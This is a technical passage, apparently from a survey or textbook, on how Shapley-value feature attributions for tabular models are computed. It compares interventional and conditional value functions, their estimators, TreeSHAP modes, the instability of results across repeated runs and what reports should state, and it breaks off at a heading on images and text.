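Interventional and single-reference Shapley values both require the model to score inputs that mix the values of two people, and some of these mixtures could not occur. In *RelShap*, Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich (2026) describe a lender's table that lists each applicant's age and life stage (young, middle or older). Age determines life stage. To find out how much age contributed to the refusal of a 35-year-old, Kernel SHAP keeps the age of 35 and takes the other values from other applicants, including a 63-year-old. The model then scores somebody who is 35 and "older". Life stage got the largest attribution, 0.23. When Lee and colleagues ruled out such mixtures, life stage got 0 and age had the largest attribution.

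The problem is almost unavoidable when some features are computed from others. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* gives the example of a model with three features, where the third is the product of the other two, X₃ = X₁ × X₂. To compute v(1,2) for the input (2, 3, 6), the interventional method keeps the 2 and the 3 and takes the third value from other people. If one of them has a product of −0.5, the model is queried on (2, 3, −0.5), which breaks the rule. Of the eight entries of v, only v(none) and v(all) are sure to use inputs that obey the rule. Inputs that break it are called off-manifold.

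### Why the output there is unreliable

A model returns an output for any input, even one that could not occur. The training data constrain the output only near the inputs they contain. Elsewhere, the output depends on how the learning method happens to extend the pattern, which is called extrapolation.

*Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) warns against explanations that depend on a model's predictions for impossible inputs. In its example, a model uses both sex and pregnancy, and shuffling the pregnancy column produces pregnant men as often as pregnant women. The paper focuses on three older tools. Permutation importance shuffles one column and records how much accuracy drops. An individual conditional expectation plot traces the prediction for one case as one of its features changes, and a partial dependence plot shows the average of these curves over all cases. That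 average is exactly the interventional v for a set of one feature, so the warning also applies to interventional Shapley values.

To see how much harm extrapolation does, Hooker and Mentch simulated an outcome that was a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise. Five features had a weight of 1. When all ten were independent, random forests, neural networks and linear models ranked them correctly. They then gave two of those five features a correlation of 0.9 with each other. The forests and networks now ranked this pair above the other three, and often above a feature with a weight of 1.2, while the linear models still ranked the features correctly.

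A smaller simulation shows where the error comes from. The outcome depends only on x₁, but x₂ is highly correlated with x₁, so there are almost no data with a high x₁ and a low x₂. For inputs with that combination, some trees in a forest average over the nearest points with a high x₁, and others over the nearest points with a low x₂, so the forest's output changes with x₂. Shuffling x₂ produces many inputs with this combination or its reverse, which makes x₂ appear to matter. Neural networks fail differently on these inputs, with outputs that vary widely from one trained network to the next.

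The forest responds to x₂ in the corners, so the importance score describes the forest correctly. But it does not correctly describe what drives the outcome, and it gives little information about the forest's predictions for actual cases.

Hooker and Mentch recommend either retraining the model without the feature or drawing its new values from a distribution that fits the other features. Both methods take extra work, and both lower the scores of correlated features, because one can substitute for the other. In data on hourly bike rentals, temperature looked important under ordinary permutation but quite unimportant when they shuffled it and retrained the model. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) repeat the warning in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* and propose three restricted designs that they say reduce or eliminate extrapolation.

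### Models that agree on every real input

The dispute over value functions is easiest to see in a family of models whose predictions nobody could tell apart on real data. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are always equal, with a mean of 0, and let

f = x₁ + c(x₁ − x₂)

The term in brackets is 0 for every real input, so the value of c doesn't affect predictions on real inputs and can't be determined from any test set. The table gives the Shapley values for the input (1,1), where the output is 1, one unit above the mean.

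| Method | c | v(none) | v(1) | v(2) | v(1,2) | Attributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 and 0 |
| Interventional | 5 | 0 | 6 | −5 | 1 | 6 and −5 |
| Conditional | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Conditional | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

The 6 and the −5 come from inputs such as (1,0) and (0,1), which are not in the data. In the data, X₂ never rises without X₁, and when both rise by one unit, the output also rises by one unit. Someone who reads the −5 as a fact about real cases would wrongly conclude that a high X₂ goes with a low output. An interventional explanation can therefore mislead readers about how the model behaves on real inputs, because it also reflects how the model behaves on inputs that never occur.

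But the conditional values don't show a difference between the models that could matter later. If the two columns hold the same income from two sources, and a software update makes the second one arrive as 0 for everybody, the applicant's input changes from (1,1) to (1,0). The model with c = 0 still returns 1, while the model with c = 5 returns 6. Only the interventional attributions showed that the second model was fragile.

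Both readings are valid. The interventional values accurately describe the model's formula, including parts of it that have never affected anyone, while the conditional values describe how the model behaves on the data as they stand. A lender who has to explain last month's refusals can ignore c, but an engineer who has to keep the system running when a data source changes needs to know it. She would learn more, though, by testing the model on the particular fault she expects, because interventional values replace the second column with everyone else's values, and few real faults do that.

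Exact copies are an extreme case. If the correlation is 0.99 instead of 1, the two models no longer agree on real inputs, and the difference between their predictions has a standard deviation of about 0.7. The two-feature formula for correlated normal features then gives conditional attributions for (1,1) of 0.505 and 0.495 for c = 0, and 0.555 and 0.445 for c = 5. At a correlation of 0.9, they are 0.55 and 0.45 for c = 0, and 1.05 and −0.05 for c = 5. So conditional values reflect the difference between the models roughly to the extent that it shows up in the data.

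*Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) gives the general form of the example. If d hidden quantities generate n features with almost no noise, real inputs satisfy n − d equations, such as x₁ − x₂ = 0 or x₃ − x₁x₂ = 0. Adding a multiple of the left-hand side of any of these equations to any of the model's inputs changes the model's formula but not its predictions on real inputs. The resulting models all have the same conditional attributions, but their interventional attributions can differ.

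#### A line with a bend

In practice, the choice of learning method can decide which of the equivalent models a user gets. Rozenfeld (2024), in *On Model Extrapolation in Marginal Shapley Values*, studies a line that is steeper above 0 than below it. X₁ follows a standard normal distribution, X₂ is 1 when X₁ is positive and 0 otherwise, and the model is

f = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₁₂x₁x₂

With β₀ = 0 and the other two coefficients equal to 1, the slope is 1 below 0 and 2 above it. A fitted formula extends both lines into the impossible regions, where X₂ contradicts the sign of X₁. A decision tree that splits on X₂ first predicts a constant in each of those regions. Another tree might never use X₂, since X₁ already contains its information. The table shows the results of Rozenfeld's formulas for the input (1,1), where the output is 2 and the average output is 0.40, assuming the trees are fine enough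 to match the lines exactly on possible inputs.

| Model | Attribution of X₁ | Attribution of X₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted formula | 1.55 | 0.05 |
| Tree that splits on X₂ first | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Tree that never uses X₂ | 1.60 | 0 |

The three models make the same prediction for every real input. Conditional attributions would be 1.00 and 0.60 for all of them.

Rozenfeld also objects that X₂'s share grows as X₁ moves away from 0. For the tree that splits on X₂ first, the share rises from 0.70 at X₁ = 1 to 1.70 at X₁ = 3, although X₂ is 1 both times. When X₁ is below 0, the fitted formula's attributions contain the extra slope β₁₂, which does not affect any prediction there. Rozenfeld still recommends interventional values.

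### Averaging only over realistic inputs

The most direct remedy is to use the conditional value function, which averages the model's output only over inputs that could occur. Frye and colleagues argue that interventional values are unreliable because they are computed from unrealistic inputs. They also reject interventional values as a way to study the model's formula, because mixing data points at random is not a controlled experiment on it.

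Frye and colleagues tested this on artificial data in which the right answer was known. Each of 10,000 points had 20 features, all noisy readings of one hidden value, 0 or 1. In the 1 percent of points that were outliers, the first five features were instead noisy readings of the opposite value. A model learned to identify the outliers with perfect accuracy. They counted an explanation of an outlier as wrong unless those five features got the five largest attributions. Interventional explanations were wrong a quarter of the time at the lowest noise level and two thirds of the time at the highest. Conditional explanations had a far lower error rate at every noise level.

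This happens because mixing features from different points creates outliers. If some features come from a point whose hidden value is 0 and the rest from a point whose hidden value is 1, the model correctly flags the result as an outlier. Outlier detection is therefore an unusually hard test for the interventional method, since the model's task is to detect broken correlations. The goal of the test is also to explain why a point is unusual in the data, which is what conditional values describe.

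Averages over a whole data set can go wrong too. In another simulation by Frye and colleagues, the features can be thought of as the severity of a disease and the intensity of treatment, and the outcome as death. Severe cases get more treatment and die more often, but among equally severe cases treatment helps slightly. The interventional method gave treatment a negative share of the model's accuracy, as if the model would do better without it, while the conditional method gave it a positive share.

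The remedy loses information about the particular model. Frye and colleagues show that if a classifier has learned the true probabilities, the conditional v(S) is the probability of the outcome given the features in S. Using a survey with ten yes-or-no questions about drug use, they trained a separate random forest on each of the 1,024 sets of features to predict whether a person had taken LSD. The average gain in accuracy from adding each feature agreed with the conditional attributions of a single forest trained on all ten. The conditional values thus showed which features were predictive, which is useful to a researcher who studies drug use but less useful to somebody who wants to know which of two equally accurate models depends on an unreliable feature.

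Conditional values also require estimating how the missing features depend on the known ones, which is itself a hard problem. Several researchers have therefore looked for a compromise between interventional and conditional values.

### Weighting each input by how common it is

Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*, keep the single reference point b but multiply the model's output by p, the density of the data at that input:

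v(S) = f(x_S, b_rest) × p(x_S, b_rest)

An impossible input has a density of 0, so it contributes nothing, whatever the model returns. In the example with two equal features, suppose 20 percent of people are at (1,1) and the reference point is (0,0). Then v is 0 for every set except the full one, where it is 0.2, so each feature gets 0.1 for every value of c.

With this function, if the outputs of two models differ by at most ε/p at every input, which allows large differences only where data are scarce, their values of v are guaranteed to differ by at most ε. Conditional values have no such guarantee, because they divide by the density of the known features. If hardly anyone shares an applicant's income, the conditional v(income) depends entirely on the model's outputs for those few people. Yeh and colleagues also list axioms that treat the model and the density alike, and prove that their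 function is the only one that meets them all.

The density is easier to estimate than the conditional distributions. On an image task, training the classifier that estimated the density took 74 seconds, while training the extra model for conditional values took 2,976 seconds.

However, the attributions no longer explain the prediction. They add up to f(x)p(x) − f(b)p(b), which is 0.2 in the example, although the model's output is 1. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics, 2023) gives an extreme example with two independent standard normal features and the model f = exp(x₁²/2). The density contains the factor exp(−x₁²/2), which cancels the model exactly. So when the method averages over many reference points, x₁ gets an attribution of 0 for every input, although it is the only feature the model uses.

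### Discarding the unrealistic inputs

Taufiq and colleagues propose a simpler restriction, ManifoldShap. It draws the missing features as the interventional method does, throws away every input that falls outside a chosen region Z, and averages the model's outputs over the rest:

v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest) | (x_S, X_rest) in Z]

Z might be the region where the density exceeds some threshold, or the smallest region that holds 99.9 percent of the data. A classifier trained to recognize realistic inputs can approximate Z. Changing the model outside Z has no effect on the attributions.

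When X₁ and X₂ are always equal, the real inputs form a line, and a value drawn at random almost never lands on it. To give the region some width, let Z be the band where the two features differ by less than w, and let both follow a standard normal distribution. The attributions for (1,1) are then as follows.

| Width w | c = 0 | c = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.52 and 0.48 |
| 1 | 0.64 and 0.36 | 2.02 and −1.02 |
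| No limit | 1 and 0 | 6 and −5 |

A narrow band nearly reproduces the conditional values, and removing the limit gives the interventional ones. Taufiq and colleagues say that the user, by choosing Z, trades off robustness against accuracy about the model's causal behaviour. They prove that, among methods of this type that ignore everything outside Z, theirs draws inputs from a distribution as close as possible to the interventional one.

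An experiment used two normally distributed features with a correlation of 0.85, where the true outcome was X₁. One model matched the outcome everywhere. The other matched it on a region containing 99.9 percent of the data and added 5 × x₂ elsewhere. The experiment measured how often X₂ got the larger attribution across 500 inputs.

| Method | Model that matches everywhere | Model that differs off the data |
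|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 0% | more than 50% |
| ManifoldShap | 4% | about 10% |

For the model that matched the true function everywhere, conditional values ranked X₂ first for more than 30 percent of inputs, and the averaged version of Yeh and colleagues' method did so for about 20 percent. ManifoldShap also did best of the four on the altered model. But the benchmark was the interventional attribution for the true function, so conditional values counted as wrong when they split credit between correlated features, as they are meant to do.

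The restriction has other drawbacks. A feature the model doesn't use can get credit, because knowing its value changes which inputs fall inside Z. The attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average within Z, instead of its average over the whole population. Taufiq and colleagues also acknowledge that the method becomes less accurate when real data fill only a thin or sparse part of the space, which is when impossible inputs are most common.

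### Choosing background data from the same group

Rozenfeld's remedy, which he calls stratified, changes only the background data. For the line with a bend, he compares an input above 0 only with other inputs above 0, so X₂ is 1 for all of them and no contradiction can arise. For the input (1,1), X₁ then gets 0.40 and X₂ gets 0. However, these values are measured from the average output above 0, which is 1.60, instead of the overall average of 0.40, so someone has to decide which feature to attribute the difference of 1.20 to.

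Rozenfeld assigns the 1.20 by causal order. If X₁ determines X₂, the 1.20 goes to X₁, and the attributions are 1.60 for X₁ and 0 for X₂. If X₂ determines the sign of X₁, the 1.20 goes to X₂, and the attributions are 0.40 for X₁ and 1.20 for X₂. These are the asymmetric Shapley values for the two orders, obtained without estimating a conditional distribution. They don't satisfy the symmetry axiom, and the method doesn't help users who don't know which feature comes first.

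Rozenfeld's real data were about 680,000 French motor insurance policies. The bonus-malus score, which depends on a driver's claims record, starts at 100 and takes years to change much. Drivers aged 18 to 23 rarely have a score near 50, while most people over 35 do. An ordinary interventional calculation therefore gives many young drivers a score that almost none of them could have earned. Rozenfeld instead compared each driver with others of the same age. The bonus-malus attributions changed a lot, rising for older drivers and falling for younger ones, while the other features' attributions hardly changed. For scores near 50, the bonus-malus attributions from the ordinary method had not depended on age.

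Nobody knows the correct attributions for these policies, so the change is not proof of an improvement. The approach also suited the data because only one strong dependence remained after he dropped a column, and age clearly comes before the score. With several groups of correlated features, a user would have to match people on many features and would soon run out of people to compare.

### Enforcing known relations between columns

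Some relations are rules, so they don't need to be estimated. Lee and colleagues' RelShap collects these rules from the structure of the database, the query that produced the table, and the table itself. A rule might be that each age belongs to one life stage, or that a region allows only certain currencies. Users can inspect the rules before applying them.

RelShap then uses the rules to add any values that the known features determine, before it fills in the rest. An age of 35 forces the life stage "middle", so v(age) always equals v(age, life stage), and life stage adds nothing once age is known. Rules can also restrict age based on life stage, so that "middle" limits age to the range seen in the data. RelShap draws whatever the rules leave open from the background data, as the interventional method does. If the rules make X₁ and X₂ equal, knowing either one fixes the other, and the attributions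 for (1,1) are 0.5 and 0.5 for every c.

To test the method, Lee and colleagues wrote a predictor that returns 1 for applicants over 50 and 0 for others. When age and life stage contradict each other, it adds a number that depends on the life stage. No real applicant triggers this addition, so they expected age to get the larger attribution. Among the sets of features that each method evaluated, the share that produced a contradiction was

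- 31.8 percent for Kernel SHAP
- 5.1 percent for ManifoldShap
- 4.8 percent for estimated conditional values
- 0 for RelShap

Kernel SHAP put life stage first more often as the addition grew. RelShap always put age first. ManifoldShap and the conditional method were less sensitive to the addition, but both still put life stage first for a substantial fraction of applicants. A true conditional distribution would never produce a contradiction, so the 4.8 percent comes from errors in estimating that distribution.

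Contradictions were more common in larger tables. Across data sets on topics such as credit, customer churn and speed dating, even the simplest set of rules detected contradictions in roughly two thirds of the feature sets that ordinary methods evaluated.

RelShap needs correct rules, but in a small table it can find a rule that holds only by coincidence. Its explanations will then reflect a relation that doesn't exist. An optional mode that traces each row back to its source has a similar risk. Only one applicant in the example is 35, so his age alone identifies him and fills in his employment and transactions. v(age) then equals the full prediction. The same happens with a single unusual value in Sundararajan and Najmi's example of the input (5,5). Lee and colleagues write that they have not tested whether people find the explanations better.

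A rule can exclude only impossible combinations of values, so unlikely ones remain. If the table contains even one 18-year-old with a bonus-malus score of 50, that combination breaks no rule, and RelShap would pair the two values just as Kernel SHAP does.

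## How are conditional values estimated, and what does the software compute?

Computing an interventional v(S) only requires running the model on one mixed input for each row of background data. With ten features and 100 background rows, explaining one prediction exactly takes about 100,000 model calls. The calculation requires no information about how the features depend on one another.

Computing a conditional v(S) requires the distribution of the missing features among people who share the applicant's known values. Each set of known features needs its own distribution, such as that of all the other features given income, or given income and debts. Ten features have 1,022 such sets, excluding the empty and full sets. All of these distributions must be estimated from the data, and different estimators give different attributions.

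### Why exact matching fails

The most direct estimator averages the model's outputs over the people in the data who have exactly the applicant's values for the features in S. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (Olsen, Glad and colleagues, 2023) notes that this average converges to the correct value as the number of matching people grows. But real data sets are small, and two people almost never have exactly the same value of a continuous feature.

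Sundararajan and Najmi's example of the input (5,5) extends to any number of features. If the applicant is in the data and nobody else shares any of her values, knowing one feature singles her out. The feature that comes first then adds the whole gap and the others add nothing. Each of the d features comes first in one order out of d, which gives

attribution of every feature = (f(x) − v(none)) / d

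With ten features, each gets a tenth of the gap, including any that the model doesn't use. When the lender's score was the applicant's income, which had a correlation of 0.8 with schooling, the true conditional attributions for the input (1,1) were 0.6 for income and 0.4 for schooling. Exact matching gives 0.5 for each, and would give the same values if schooling were unrelated to income.

### Drawing the missing features

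Practical estimators make an assumption that lets them use data from people who are similar to the applicant but not exact matches. In the lender example, a good estimator should return 0.8 for v(schooling), the expected score of someone with the applicant's schooling.

The Gaussian method, one of three that Aas and colleagues used, assumes that the features jointly follow a normal distribution. The program estimates their means, variances and covariances once. For each set S, it uses the standard formulas to find the distribution of the missing features, draws many samples from it, runs the model on each and averages the outputs. Among people with the applicant's schooling, income has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.6, so the average score is near 0.8.

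Running the model once, on the mean of the missing features, is again exact for linear models but not in general. Suppose the output is the lender's decision, 1 for an income of at least 1 and 0 otherwise. People with this schooling have a mean income of 0.8, so running the model on the mean gives v(schooling) = 0. But 37 percent of them have an income of at least 1, so the correct value is 0.37.

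Real incomes are skewed because a few people earn far more than the rest. The Gaussian copula method keeps each feature's distribution and assumes normality only for the dependence between features. It converts each value to its percentile and then to the normal value at that percentile, draws the missing values on this scale, and converts them back. It can still be inaccurate when two features depend on each other more strongly at low values than at high ones.

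The weighted-neighbour method, which Olsen and colleagues call empirical, makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution:

1. It measures the distance D between the applicant and each training case on the features in S, allowing for their spread and correlation.
2. It gives each case a weight of exp(−D²/2σ²), where the bandwidth σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.
3. It copies the applicant's known values into each case, runs the model and takes the weighted average of the outputs.

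Suppose the training data are three people with schooling of 1.2, 0.5 and −1 and incomes of 1.1, 0.3 and −0.8. The applicant's schooling is 1. With a bandwidth of 0.1, only the nearest person counts and v(schooling) is 1.10. With a bandwidth of 0.5, v(schooling) is 0.78. With a very large bandwidth, everyone counts equally and v(schooling) is 0.20, the interventional value. A narrow bandwidth brings back the problem of exact matching, and a wide one ignores the dependence between features. Choosing a bandwidth gets harder as S grows, because hardly anyone resembles the applicant on many features at once.

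Other methods learn the groups or the distribution with a more flexible model. A conditional inference tree splits the training cases on a known feature when a statistical test finds that the missing features depend on it. The program then draws the missing values from the training cases in the applicant's final group. Trees can handle categories such as occupation, which the Gaussian formulas cannot, but the program must fit a separate tree for each S.

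A variational autoencoder can handle all sets of known features with one neural network. During training, the program hides random features and the network learns to fill them in. The network maps the known features to a distribution over a few latent variables, samples from that distribution, and converts the sample into values for the missing features.

### Predicting the model's output instead

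Regression can estimate v(S) without generating values for the missing features. The conditional average has the smallest expected squared error of any prediction of the model's output that uses only the features in S. A program can therefore run the model on the training data, save the outputs, and train a second model to predict them from the features in S alone. The second model's prediction for the applicant is the estimate of v(S). In the lender example, a linear regression of the score on schooling has a slope of 0.8, so it predicts 0.8 for her.

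Separate regression trains one such model for every set S. Surrogate regression trains a single model on an enlarged table that repeats each training case once for each set. If there are three features and only the first is known, the row is (x₁, 0, 0) followed by the markers (0, 1, 1). A marker of 1 means the feature is missing, which distinguishes a missing value from a real 0. The table doubles in length with each added feature, so for large problems the model has to be trained on a sample of the rows.

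Olsen and colleagues found that regression is often slow to train but quick to produce explanations, while methods that sample the missing features are often quick to train but slow to produce explanations. A bank that explains every refusal would probably prefer regression, but an analyst with only a few cases might not want to wait for the training.

### Which estimator is most accurate?

Olsen and colleagues compared six classes of estimator: independence (which gives interventional values), weighted neighbours, parametric methods such as the Gaussian and the copula, generative methods such as trees and autoencoders, and the two kinds of regression. They began their simulations with a simple model and made it gradually more complex while varying the size of the training data and the strength of the dependence between features. They also used real data sets.

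Parametric methods were generally the most accurate when their assumptions were nearly correct. When the distribution is unknown, Olsen and colleagues recommend either a generative method or a regression model similar in form to the model being explained, such as a forest if that model is a forest.

In *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, Olsen and Christensen (2026) tested a new type of regression model, TabPFN, on the hardest of the earlier simulations and on the earlier real data. TabPFN is a neural network pretrained on more than 100 million artificial data sets. It takes a table of training cases as part of its input and predicts new cases without further training. This suits separate regression, because training an ordinary neural network thousands of times takes too long.

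The simulation had eight normally distributed features, 1,000 training cases and 250 cases to explain. Because Olsen and Christensen knew the true distribution, they could calculate the true Shapley values and measure each method's average error. Parametric methods did best, as expected on normal data, but got much worse when the researchers switched to a different distribution. TabPFN was the most accurate regression method and also beat the generative methods when neighbouring features had a correlation of 0.5 or 0.9.

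Nobody knows the true values for real data, so Olsen and Christensen used a score from Frye and colleagues, the average squared gap between f(x) and the estimated v(S) over all sets and test cases. Even perfect estimates score above 0, because the known features rarely determine the prediction. That unavoidable part is the same for every method, so differences between scores reflect differences in estimation error. The table shows the scores for selected methods. Lower is better, and only scores in the same column are comparable.

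| Method | Abalone (smooth model) | Diabetes (linear model) | Wine (random forest) | Census income (boosted trees) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | 9.144 | 0.196 | 0.145 | 0.041 |
| Variational autoencoder | 1.180 | 0.128 | 0.093 | 0.027 |
| Separate linear regressions | 1.581 | 0.126 | 0.146 | 0.043 |
| Separate random forests | 1.259 | 0.143 | 0.071 | 0.027 |
| Separate TabPFN | 1.142 | 0.125 | 0.129 | 0.029 |

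On the abalone data, which describe shellfish by eight features, TabPFN's score was only about 3 percent better than the autoencoder's. The estimates could have improved much more, since there may be no way to reduce most of either score. TabPFN took about 4 minutes and the autoencoder about 12 hours. On the census data, TabPFN took three days and the tree-based alternative took 35 days. TabPFN ran on a graphics processor and the other methods on ordinary processors, so these times show only roughly how much faster it is.

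The wine results don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that TabPFN is only marginally worse than the best method where it does not win. The version in the table, which had also trained on real data, scored 0.129 against 0.071 for random forests. The versions trained only on artificial data scored between 0.142 and 0.145, hardly better than assuming that the features are independent. Olsen and Christensen had expected a smooth regression model to have trouble with a random forest's output because it changes in steps.

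The diabetes column supports the advice to match the regression to the model. Linear regressions scored within 0.001 of TabPFN and took 1.9 seconds instead of about 14 minutes. All of these scores measure how well a method estimates the conditional value function, not whether a better estimate makes the explanation more faithful.

### The two modes of TreeSHAP

Many models for tabular data are decision trees or sums of trees, and a program can use the tree structure to compute Shapley values without going through every set of features. TreeSHAP, an algorithm by Lundberg and colleagues, has two modes. The interventional mode computes exact interventional values for the background data the user supplies.

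The path-dependent mode uses no background data. In each tree, it follows the applicant's value at a split on a known feature. At a split on a missing feature, it takes both branches and weights each by the share of training cases at that split that took it. A feature that the trees never use gets 0, as it does with the interventional method. But the results generally match neither the interventional nor the conditional definition, because they depend on the order of the splits.

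The moving company's model, which outputs 1 only for men who lift well, is an example of this if we change the data. Suppose 100 applicants include 40 men who lift well, 10 men who do not, 10 women who lift well and 40 women who do not. One tree splits on sex first and then, among the men, on lifting. Another splits on lifting first and then, among the good lifters, on sex. Both trees give the same output for every input. The table shows the attributions for the score of a man who lifts well.

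| Method | v(none) | v(male) | v(lifter) | v(both) | Attribution of "male" | Attribution of "lifter" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Conditional | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Path-dependent, sex first | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Path-dependent, lifting first | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.45 |

When the tree splits on sex first and only the sex is known, the program follows the men's branch, where 40 of the 50 training cases lift well, and returns the conditional value, 0.8. When only the lifting is known, it weights the first split by the share of men among all applicants and returns the interventional value, 0.5. The path-dependent mode therefore mixes the two definitions. It gives the feature at the top of the tree three times as much credit as the other, although both play the same role in the model and the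 data. With a continuous feature, it also conditions only on which side of the split the value falls, such as an income above 1, not on the exact income.

In an ensemble with many trees, such differences may partly cancel out, but it would still be a mistake to treat path-dependent values as conditional ones. Sarpong and Commey suggest reporting interventional TreeSHAP by default and discussing "conditional TreeSHAP" when features are closely related. Using the path-dependent mode for the second step will produce values that are neither interventional nor conditional.

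#### What the packages do by default

*Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* notes that recent releases default to the interventional mode, and *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* also identifies this as the version in the Python package shap. This mode must average over background data, so a user who supplies only a trained tree model can get only path-dependent values.

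The shapr package for R and Python specializes in conditional Shapley values. It offers a broad range of estimators, and different estimators can give different values for the same prediction, so a report has to name the estimator as well as the package.

### How much do repeated runs agree?

Attributions for the same model, applicant and method can change from run to run because the software draws random samples. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a refused applicant from a German credit data set. The model assigned a 94 percent probability that she was a bad risk. In one run, the three most important features were the loan amount, her existing credits and the length of the loan. In another, they were her savings, her checking account and her credit history.

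Hwang and colleagues measured how often this happens by running Kernel SHAP, the general-purpose interventional method, five times for each test case. Each run drew 100 new rows of background data, a number often used in the official tutorials. On a data set of 45,000 borrowers, two runs on the same neural network ranked different features first in 43 percent of comparisons. On the German credit data, the figure was 4 percent.

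The attributions were almost identical across runs by the usual measure of distance between two sets of numbers. But when several features have nearly equal attributions, a small change is enough to alter their ranking, and readers often see only the ranking. On the large data set, the top three features differed in 49 percent of comparisons with 100 rows of background data and in 19 percent with 1,600 rows. Even with 100 rows, explaining all 9,000 test cases a single time took about 24 hours on a graphics processor.

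Hwang and colleagues also checked whether conditional estimates are more stable than interventional ones. They used two neural networks and 79 test cases from a diabetes data set with eight features. The conditional estimates came from conditional inference trees fitted to 313 training cases, with 1,000 random draws. The interventional estimates came from Kernel SHAP with 100 background rows. They ran each method five times, which gives ten pairs of runs per test case for each method.

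| Neural network | Same top three, conditional | Same top three, interventional |
|---|---|---|
| FT-Transformer | 85.7% | 73.8% |
| Multilayer perceptron | 82.2% | 80.1% |
| Average | 83.9% | 77.0% |

This doesn't show that conditioning makes explanations more stable. The conditional method used ten times as many random draws and the same 313 training cases in every run, while the interventional method used new background rows each time. Hwang and colleagues say that the comparison does not isolate the effect of conditioning. In a separate test on the same data, using all 313 training cases as background data nearly eliminated the disagreement between interventional runs. Eight features have only 256 sets, few enough for Kernel SHAP to evaluate them all, so that test involved no random sampling.

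Stability also doesn't show that an estimate is correct. If the inference trees wrongly estimate how two features depend on each other, every run repeats the error. Hwang and colleagues give an example with interventional values, where some users shorten the calculation by replacing the background data with the centres of clusters found by the K-means algorithm. The runs then agree closely. But for a decision tree on the large credit data set, the top three features differed from those based on the full background data in 89 percent of comparisons, against 6 percent when 100 random rows were used. The cluster centres are a different comparison group from the full data, so the software was consistently computing different Shapley values.

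### Confidence intervals for conditional importance

Repeating a run shows the error from random draws, but not the error from estimating the distributions on limited data. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* offers confidence intervals meant to account for both errors. They apply to a feature's importance over the whole population, not to its attribution for one person.

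The method starts from a different value function, the negative of the average squared gap between the model's output and the conditional v(S):

V(S) = −E[(f(X) − v(S))²]

A feature is important if knowing it makes the model's output easier to predict. The method estimates the distributions with a copula on one part of the data and calculates importance on another, so that the copula isn't judged on the cases it was fitted to. It then averages the results over cases and calculates the standard error from their spread.

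If the program estimates v(S) from a few random draws, noise in the estimate makes the squared gap too large on average, even when the estimate is unbiased. The method therefore splits the draws into halves, estimates v(S) from each, and multiplies the two gaps instead of squaring one. The noise in the two halves is independent, so on average it cancels.

In simulations with 500 cases and five independent features, the 95 percent intervals contained the true importance 91 to 96 percent of the time. When two features had a correlation of 0.9, the intervals for those features contained it only 73 and 68 percent of the time, because the method underestimated the uncertainty in its estimates. Larger samples did not fix this. Coverage also fell, to 80 and 88 percent for the two dependent features, when the real dependence was strongest at low values, which the copula did not capture.

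Another simulation used the model f = 2x₁ + x₃ and an unused feature x₂ that had a correlation of 0.8 with x₁. The true conditional importance of x₂ is 1.28, and its interventional importance is 0. The conditional intervals for x₂ excluded 0 in all 60 repetitions, so the method reliably detected the information x₂ shares with x₁. However, the intervals were too narrow and contained 1.28 only 70 percent of the time. This weakness is important because correlated features are the ones for which the choice between conditional and interventional values matters. For correlations of about 0.9 or more, the paper recommends treating the correlated features as one group or estimating the uncertainty by resampling the data.

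### What a report should state

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use attributions, which they don't present as an agreed standard. A study following it would report the model and the exact output being explained, what counts as a feature, the reference point or background data, and the value function. It would also report how the software chose the sets of features, which axioms the method satisfies, and how many samples and which random seeds the software used, with an estimate of the uncertainty. The remaining items are a check that the attributions change when the model's weights are randomized, measures of faithfulness and stability, and the known weaknesses that apply.

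They illustrate it with a credit model explained by interventional TreeSHAP, using 1,000 reference cases from the training data. The example's entry on approximation reads "exact computation; no sampling error". That is true only for those 1,000 cases. If the intended comparison is with all the training data, the 1,000 cases are a sample, and a different sample would give somewhat different attributions, as Hwang and colleagues' results show. A more complete entry would report how much the attributions vary between samples.

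Hwang and colleagues propose replacing the single explanation with a summary of several runs. For the refused German applicant, they list each feature's median attribution, its range, its highest and lowest rank, and how often it ranked in the top three. No feature ranked in the top three in more than three of the five runs, so a lender that saw this table would have little reason to single out three main causes.

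A complete technical report can still mislead a reader who doesn't know what an attribution means. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* describes a hypothetical doctor who uses a model to predict heart disease. For a 43-year-old patient, age has an interventional attribution of −0.22. A plot of many patients shows higher attributions at higher ages, so the doctor may conclude that the model would predict a higher risk if this patient were older. In one of the paper's examples, the prediction falls with age, because changing the age also changes the attributions of the other features.

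The proposed remedy is a card that comes with the explanation. The patient's 50 nearest neighbours define a region around him, and the card plots their attributions for age. For every patient in the region, the provider varies the age, holds the other features fixed and records how the prediction changes. Two dotted lines on the plot mark the largest and smallest changes. If the lines are close together, the doctor can read the plot roughly as the effect of age on the prediction. If they are far apart, the card includes a warning against this reading.

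The paper argues that such cards could help companies comply with Article 13 of the EU AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to give the organizations that use them the information they need to interpret the output. Article 13 will apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027.

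## What counts as a removed input in images, text and the inside of a neural network?

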